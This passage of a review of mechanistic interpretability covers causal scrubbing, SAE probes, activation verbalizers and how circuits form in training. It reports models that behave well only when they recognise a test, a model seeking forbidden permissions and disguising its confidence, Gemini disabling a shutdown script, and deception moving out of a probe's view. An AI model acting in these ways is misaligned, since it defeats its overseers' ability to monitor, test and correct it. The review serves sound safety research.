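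To see where this effect came from, the researchers removed the component of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Removing it should have made no difference, but the effect fell to 13.5%, so most of the effect had come through the dormant pathway. The effect of a direction in the residual stream fell much less in the corresponding check, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Some researchers dispute that such results are illusions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their simplest toy network the distinction between the real route and the dormant one is artificial, because rotating the coordinates swaps them. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that explanations from distributed alignment search still let people predict and control the output. That is a good defence of the method as a tool for control, but it gives weaker support to the claim that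 the model normally works this way.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing the effect of any learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In GPT-2 small, if one direction contributes 46.7% and the whole layer contributes −8%, the rest of the layer must contribute about −55%. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions because it doesn't account for opposing effects in the rest of the layer. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned with the usual objective moved the output three times as far as swapping the whole state just before the output. Most of the excess generally disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the network's own effect.

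If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it, that is a reason to suspect a dormant pathway, but it doesn't prove there was one. Patching the residual-stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' check also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%).

Removing a component can cause the opposite mistake, because other components may take over its function. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that some of these substitute components are normally inactive. Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer. Its backup, B, adds nothing while A is working and 2.5 when A is missing. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.5, and removing B doesn't lower it at all, but removing both lowers it by 3. A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude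 that neither matters much.

Testing combinations of components would reveal that B is a backup for A, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. It is also unclear whether B belongs in the explanation. An explanation without B is correct for every ordinary run of the model but wrong about what happens when A fails.

### Causal scrubbing and compact proofs

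Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test than swapping one variable at a time. Researchers replace all the activations that, under a given hypothesis, can be exchanged without changing the model's behaviour. The replacements come from other, randomly chosen inputs, and the researchers measure how much of the model's performance remains. In the XOR network, the hypothesis that u computes OR implies that its values on 01, 10 and 11 are interchangeable. The swap between 10 and 11 shows that they aren't. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can receive activations from any input, so an explanation also fails if it omits something the model needs.

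Redwood Research applied the test to a model that checks whether brackets are balanced, and to the way a small language model repeats earlier patterns in its text. Applying it to larger models takes much more work and computation, mostly because someone first has to write a hypothesis that covers every part that matters. The number of runs also grows, because the test draws separate inputs for each branch of the computation. If each component depends on three earlier ones, a hypothesis six steps deep has 3⁶, or 729, branches at its deepest level.

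A model can also pass because the hypothesis claims very little. If a researcher says that every activation matters, there is nothing to exchange, so performance does not change. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

Causal scrubbing relies on sampled inputs, so it can miss a rare input on which the explanation fails. With compact proofs, researchers instead use their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model across all possible inputs. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how high that minimum is. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024, using small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers.

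A model that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. Someone can prove its accuracy by running all of them, without understanding how the model works. If they know that it compares numbers in pairs, they might need to check only the 4,096 pairs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Running them all is impossible, so a proof of its accuracy has to rely on understanding how it works.

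A proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5, and the explanation leaves four errors that could each reduce the lead by up to 0.5. In practice the errors might mostly cancel, but the proof has to allow for a total of 2, so it can't guarantee that the model gives the right answer. The reconstruction errors of SAEs and transcoders are errors of this kind, and a large model would have them in every layer. Even a successful proof wouldn't show that its explanation is the only one, since a different explanation of the same model could lead to an equally short proof.

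### Ways to narrow the choice

The theorem about unrestricted maps is a reason to allow only simple ones, such as rotations, and so is the fact that a later layer can easily read information that lies along a direction. But simple maps can also find things that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found a supposed feature through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, as if "the woman" required "are", though English has no such rule. The map had linked a direction that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated direction that affects the verb.

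They found a more plausible-looking case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. If the model adds by carrying a one from the units to the tens, then replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The learned map was good at producing such changes. Yet when the researchers deleted the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model probably makes little use of those dimensions for addition, although backup components could also explain the small drop.

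Preferring simpler explanations is only of limited help. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by its simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Simplicity also depends on which operations count as basic, as the two XOR circuits show. If the basic operations are AND, OR and NOT, "either but not both" takes four operations and "one without the other" takes five. If "AND NOT" also counts as a single operation, both take three. Training also need not produce the mechanism that people find simplest.

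A better safeguard is to test explanations on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, but they say a good explanation should also help predict what the network does in situations not used to find the map. The 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this view, because the flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. However, the false gender feature in *Parasite Features* worked on sentences that the researchers had held back, so new examples of the same kind are not enough. A test has to change something that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as replacing the letters in the matching task with arrows.

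We can also require an explanation to match more than the model's outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Requiring explanatory faithfulness rules out "one without the other" as an account of the small network above, since neither u nor v computes "a AND NOT b".

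The standard is less decisive about u itself, where XOR fits only slightly better than OR. If u's values of 0, 2, 2 and 1 are approximated with only two numbers, the smallest total squared error is 0.50 when the numbers follow XOR and 0.67 when they follow OR. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation. Even if they are right, researchers have to decide how close a match must be and how to translate a variable such as OR into activations.

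The remaining option is to accept several descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output can label u either "OR" or "XOR". The choice matters to someone who wants to edit u, because the two labels imply different results when its value changes from 2 to 1.

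## What is partial understanding good for?

How complete an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave one strange answer may need to identify only the few features behind it. To guarantee that the model will never deceive its users, the researcher would have to know about everything in it that could lead to deception, including mechanisms nobody has thought to look for.

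### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Suppose a model has ten separate mechanisms that can each lead to deceptive answers, and a tool has a 30% chance of revealing each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it reveals at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, but the chance that it reveals all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. An auditor with this tool would very probably discover that the model can deceive people. But the tool would reveal only three mechanisms on average, so an auditor who fixed everything it revealed would typically leave seven in place. The tool would need a 99.5% chance of revealing each mechanism to have a 95% chance of revealing all ten.

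Real tools are probably worse at ruling problems out than this example suggests, because their gaps aren't random. SAEs tend to miss rare concepts even when they reconstruct activations well, and a dangerous mechanism may be active only in rare situations.

Many researchers were excited about SAEs because they hoped for near-complete coverage. Sam Marks of Anthropic connects this hope with "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He was not counting on it himself. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

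Behavioural tests can't rule out every problem either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. Partial understanding of a model's internals can still help if it catches problems that the tests miss. If the tests and an internal method each miss 40% of problems, together they miss only 16% when their misses are independent, but still 40% when they miss the same problems.

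### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported whether SAEs had helped them with a practical task, recognising prompts in which the user wants the model to do something harmful. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are about the simplest classifiers there are. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the model's activation, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few dictionary entries in place of x. The researchers expected the SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that can use only a few readable concepts has less room to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

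The researchers used a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals, to some harmful prompts. They made other prompts harmless while keeping the alarming words, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The hardest test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making alarming text harmless.

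The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using the single best SAE entry couldn't fit the training prompts. With about 20 entries, SAE probes did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

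The SAEs had also discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations performed only 0.0018 worse on new prompts of a familiar kind, but 0.048 worse on the unfamiliar ones. Lost information that barely affects performance in an ordinary test can therefore matter much more when the inputs change.

The SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAEs. They suspect that they could have found the differences in other ways, since Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with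 simple methods.

Researchers disagree about how much the result counts against SAEs. Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might not have produced a better classifier, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the limits of interpretability on this task than about SAEs in particular. Smith and colleagues accept that "harmful intent", as the people who labelled the prompts understood it, may not be a simple combination of concepts the model uses. But they had wanted SAEs to be useful for exactly this kind of task. They also changed direction partly because other groups had reported disappointing results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and because the few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings.

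A linear probe can detect harmful requests without showing what the model does with them, and researchers can't train one without labelled examples. Marks thinks that most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where people know what they want to detect but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, one model might give the answer it has worked out to be correct, while another gives the answer it predicts people will believe. If people are right in every available example, both models give the same answers, so researchers can't use those examples to tell the two apart.

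### Where looking inside helped

Anthropic faced a problem of this kind when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

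The team needed only one useful direction to show that the 0% was misleading. It is much less certain that the model would misbehave 8% of the time in real use. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher, but changing a model's activations can also disturb other things and cause misbehaviour by itself. Astral Codex Ten raises similar doubts about a later experiment on Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic didn't report how much awareness the intervention had removed or whether it had made the model less capable.

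In the Sonnet case, the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game tested whether people could find a problem without being told what it was. Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and other researchers then tried to discover the goal. Because Marks and colleagues knew the goal, they could check the other researchers' conclusions, which is rarely possible with a model whose goals nobody planted.

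Nanda and colleagues count extracting the hidden goal as a success for SAEs, but the evidence that SAEs were necessary is weaker. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, also worked well for studying the training data in the game. He concluded that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than he had thought.

Success in the game is evidence that investigators can find a planted goal, but not that they can tell when a model has no hidden goal. To test that, the designers would have to include models without planted goals and count how often investigators correctly reported finding none. Even then, a goal planted in a few rounds of fine-tuning may be easier or harder to find than one that develops in ordinary training.

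Investigators also hope to repair the problems they find. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* looks forward to tracing problems to their root causes and fixing them with precise edits. Such edits can backfire when understanding is partial. Astral Codex Ten describes an investigation of cases in which Claude Mythos tried to gain permissions it was not supposed to have. Anthropic found active SAE features for security risks and unsafe code. When its researchers suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that an action was too risky. The labels were accurate, but they did not show whether the features were pushing the model towards the action or holding it back.

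Partial findings have been more reliably useful to people who build models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts points to induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The discovery of these heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. The designers didn't need a complete explanation of the old models because they could measure whether the new ones were better.

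### Translating activations into text

An investigator who doesn't know what to look for has to read many SAE entries, each with its own label. Several newer tools are meant to produce a plain description of an activation instead. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. As Astral Codex Ten explains, researchers generally give an interpreter model the activations of another model and reward it for correct statements about the text that produced them or about something else the researchers know, such as hidden instructions. A user can then ask the interpreter about activations for which nobody has the answer.

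The interpreter is trained only on questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so it may fail on kinds of misbehaviour that differ from its training examples. It also tends to guess when it lacks the information to answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such answers. Its method resembles an SAE with English text in the middle. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

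1. The verbalizer receives an activation x and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation x̂.
3. Training rewards the pair for making x̂ close to x.

To do well, the verbalizer has to put information about the activation into its description. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested, and they included facts the model had inferred about a user, such as their occupation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model appeared to have recognised a test without saying so in its output.

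The researchers also tried the tool on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to act against its developers' intentions. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is an advantage over semantic search, which an outside auditor can't use without that data.

The training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a passage about gardening" whenever the model recognised that it was being tested, and the reconstructor learned to turn those words into the right activation. The pair would get a full reward for a false description. Starting the verbalizer and reconstructor as copies of an ordinary language model makes such a code less likely, because both begin with the usual meanings of words. A milder error is harder to prevent. If an activation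 shows that the user is a nurse, and the verbalizer writes "a nurse from Leeds", the reconstructor can ignore "from Leeds". The reward stays the same, and a reader can't tell which detail came from the activation.

The danger is greatest when a description is both plausible and alarming. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts someone is trying to monitor. Using the same model as both subject and interpreter is also a problem if people worry that the model is hiding something.

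Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. For example, if a description attributes the model's suspicion of a test to a fake-looking email address, researchers can substitute a realistic address and see whether the suspicion disappears. They can also compare a description with what the model does next. In one case that Astral Codex Ten describes, Claude Mythos had accidentally come across the answers to a task. According to the verbalizer, the model was going to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. The model did answer this way, which supports the description but can't confirm the motive, since a model might report low confidence for other reasons.

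### Why two laboratories changed their aims

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, explains why DeepMind's team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, judging progress mainly by how well a dictionary reconstructed activations with few active entries. Nanda and colleagues came to think this work had taught them little, because nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. Near-complete understanding still looked far off, and rapid AI progress had created new safety problems that they could study immediately.

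They now recommend starting from a real goal, choosing a task that would show progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, and found that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

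Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and it now puts more weight on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to reach, whereas translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

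DeepMind's shutdown example worked because Gemini's written reasoning revealed the confusion, but Lindsey expects that kind of evidence to become less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Lindsey thinks these developments make it more urgent to study what happens inside models, even if the resulting understanding is incomplete.

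Others are also using partial methods. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

Choosing research by its results on practical tasks can mislead researchers, because the tasks can be poor stand-ins for the real problem. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly considers lying. It could get a perfect score on a test full of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their task could differ from the goal, but researchers can only check for differences they think of.

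### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Some researchers still think full understanding is worth pursuing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that people might understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Cammarata also hopes to explain whole networks.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, makes a more detailed case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding mechanisms is most valuable when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were hiding its intentions. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that seems to work today might fail on them without warning. Developers have a better chance of predicting such a failure if they know why the method works.

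Gao argues that ambitious research does have ways to measure progress. One test is to replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and see whether its performance suffers. Another is causal scrubbing. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and others can devise, so the field has a clear direction for improvement.

Gao's main evidence of progress comes from models that OpenAI trained to have few connections. A 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. In the new models, Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. These explanations are much easier to read, but the models were built to be readable. Neurons and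 connections outside the chosen circuits are much harder to interpret. Gao expects the approach to extend to existing models, but his post doesn't show that it does.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that a large model is a complex system whose behaviour may not reduce to any explanation short enough for a person to understand. They prefer to start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations rather than from its smallest parts.

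A commenter on Gao's post argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowing about the whole model, because one has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere would overturn the answer. Backup components make this a problem in practice as well as in theory. The commenter asked what still separates researchers' work from the pragmatic kind if they settle for explanations that are merely more reliable than the alternatives. In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda similarly sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model to give the robust assurances that some people want.

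These objections are strong against the promise of a guarantee but weaker against Gao's actual programme, which is to understand small models thoroughly and use that knowledge to understand larger ones. The commenter supports most of that work. Nanda and colleagues want more researchers to move towards practical problems, but they don't think the work should stop, and they accept that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs.

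One argument for deeper understanding is that training a model against a detector can make the detector fail. Suppose a probe detects deception along one direction, and training penalises the model whenever the probe responds. If deception still earns the model rewards, training can move the same information to a direction the probe doesn't read, and the model would go on deceiving undetected. Another commenter on Gao's post suggested that a fuller understanding might hold up better under such training and would let developers correct the cause of the deception instead of penalising the signal. Nobody can test that on a frontier model yet, because nobody understands one well enough.

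## What can be observed as structures form in training?

Most of the findings so far come from finished models. Researchers study how a model's parts form by running the same tests on checkpoints from partway through training. The simplest approach is to measure one ability at every checkpoint, which shows when the ability appeared but not what changed inside the model. Comparing the internals is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a model can represent the same feature along different directions at different checkpoints, so a probe or SAE fitted to one checkpoint works less well on another.

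The comparison is easier when researchers already know which structure to look for. The best-known example in language models is the induction head.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text, and it relies on a second attention head in an earlier layer. Take the sentence about Aunt Sally, which ends with a second "Aunt":

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector for "Sally" now records that "Aunt" came just before.
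2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Aunt", with these records. The record at "Sally" matches, so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The head copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises the score for "Sally" as the next token.

Step 2 needs the output of step 1, so a model with only one layer can't contain this circuit. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for the circuit with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

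Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much the models benefited from earlier text by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens:

in-context learning = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

In every model with more than one layer, this number rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed roughly constant. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives values of less than 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 after it. Since the loss is −log p, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, while the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

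A structure that forms as an ability improves may not be the cause of the improvement. In small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found strong evidence that induction heads produced most of the in-context learning. They also changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, and the improvement in in-context learning changed its timing to match. For large models their evidence was mainly correlational, so something else that formed at the same time could account for part of the improvement.

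### Addition on a clock face

A much smaller task has allowed a more complete account. Some networks fit their training examples early but get new examples right only much later, a pattern called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, where the total starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. A one-layer network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs soon got all of them right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

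The finished network adds by rotating. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding these angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. This matches 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Rotation wraps around without an extra step because a full turn returns to the same place.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using the identities

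cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5. The angle-addition identities combine these into 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and 60°. On the clock, 2 is at 60° and scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

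With 113 positions on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so a neighbouring answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right one. The network widens this gap by using several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, adding 1 moves the position by k/113 of a turn. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each circle has near ties, but they involve different wrong answers on different circles. With frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high is 112/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, that answer scores only 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right one.

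To test this account, the researchers deleted components of the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

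### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished network worked, so they could look for the same method at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, numbers that track a mechanism while it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed.

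| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

At first the network memorises the training pairs, which here means only that it fits them in some way other than rotation. It does not use the key frequencies, so removing them does not worsen the fit. During circuit formation, its answers to the same pairs depend increasingly on rotation. Neither the training loss nor the loss on new pairs shows this change, because both stay flat for about 8,000 epochs.

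The jump comes late because the older components still interfere with the new ones. Suppose that on a new pair the rotation circuit favours the right answer by 2 points, but the remaining memorising components favour a wrong answer by 3, so the network answers incorrectly. If training gradually shrinks the 3 to 2.5 and then to 1.9, the answer becomes correct at the last step, although nothing inside the network has changed abruptly. In the experiment, the shrinking came from weight decay, a part of the training rule that continually pushes weights towards zero.

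Similar delays occur in larger networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two studies that found them. In one, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before a model improved on a grammar test. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual performance was still on a plateau. A developer who monitored a model's internals could in principle anticipate an ability before it appeared in test results.

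Nobody could have computed restricted loss during the original training run, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work on one artificial task. Language models are trained on far more data, usually with far fewer passes through it, so the lengths of these phases are weak evidence of when abilities will appear in them.

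### Following features with a shared dictionary

Language models learn far too many things for researchers to reverse-engineer each one first. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations that all the checkpoints produce on the same token, and calculates one strength for each dictionary entry. It then rebuilds the activation at each checkpoint t:

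x̂ₜ = c₁f₁,ₜ + c₂f₂,ₜ + …

An entry's strength c is the same for every checkpoint, but it has a separate direction f for each checkpoint. The sparsity penalty multiplies the entry's strength by the length of its direction, so if the entry doesn't help rebuild an early checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there almost to zero. The length of the direction at each checkpoint is therefore an estimate of how strongly the feature is present at that point in training.

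In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. This fits Heap and colleagues' earlier finding that SAEs produce readable features even for random networks. Most of the other features began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Some appeared abruptly and others built up slowly. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

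The features' directions also turned sharply around step 1,000, and the new directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. A researcher who used a feature's direction from the finished model to look for it at step 500 would measure close to zero, even if the model already represented the feature in another direction. The crosscoder avoids this mistake because it learns a separate direction for each checkpoint.

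Simple features tended to appear first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features for induction mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That order makes sense because induction heads need information about previous tokens. The general trend is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4's complexity ratings of 100 features had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which each feature peaked, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation.

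A shared dictionary can also make a feature seem to form earlier than it did. For example, the finished model might have a feature for plural nouns, while an early checkpoint only detects words ending in "s". Both are active on many of the same words, so the crosscoder could reduce its error by giving the plural-noun entry a direction at the early checkpoint too. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages such mismatches, because the entry would then be active on the wrong words. They also checked the lengths of the directions against linear probes. But two features that nearly always occur together would be hard to separate this way.

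A long direction shows that a feature is present, but the model may not use it for a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much each feature helped a model choose the right verb form, as in "the girl runs". If Eₜ is the estimated effect of switching the feature off at checkpoint t, then

share at checkpoint 1 = |E₁| / (|E₁| + |E₂| + |E₃|)

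and likewise for the other two. They compared Pythia 1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. An entry for the word fragment "ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered less as training went on. An entry for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

The model went on replacing detectors for particular word fragments with more general grammatical ones after its accuracy on these grammar tests had levelled off. Accuracy had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then barely moved, so the accuracy curve alone would not reveal this change. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese also overlapped more at the end of training than at 55 billion tokens, although accuracy was about the same. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose, and that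 features from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret. With only three checkpoints, they would also miss anything that formed and disappeared between two of them.

### The same ability in different heads

Individual attention heads can change function while the model keeps an ability. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads at up to ten checkpoints of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. The test used random tokens in which a pair A B appeared once and A appeared again later. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, its attention to B was at least 50 times its attention to an average position.

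Pythia had at least three such heads by about 6 billion tokens, OLMoE by 20 billion and OLMo by 23 billion. OLMoE may have had them earlier, because its first released checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. The Pythia heads appeared much earlier than the crosscoder's induction features, most of which appeared after more than 20 billion tokens. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because the crosscoder result comes from a larger Pythia model and from features in one middle layer instead of attention patterns. But the date when induction formed depends heavily on what one counts as induction.

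Xu then compared the induction heads present when the circuit first appeared with those in the finished model. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was about a third in all three models. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end, with one falling from 165 times the baseline to 3 times. A researcher who studied only OLMoE's finished model would have no reason to suspect that those two had once been induction heads.

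A head that lost the pattern could still contribute to the circuit. Xu switched off such heads and measured how often the model still completed the A B pattern. Three heads in Pythia had turned into attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not lower it by the end of training. But one of the OLMoE heads had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, which can also contribute to induction. Removing it from the finished model lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that accuracy on this artificial test was only about 4 to 5%.

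Xu had only one training run of each model, so we can't tell which changes would happen again with another random seed. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, could check this because their model was small enough to train from four seeds. It had 3 million parameters and two attention layers with eight heads each.

They used a measure called susceptibility. For one head and one token in its context, it can be described as follows.

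1. Make many small random changes to the head's weights, favouring changes that leave the model's overall loss low.
2. For each change, record how much the overall loss rises, and how much the loss on this token rises compared with the average.
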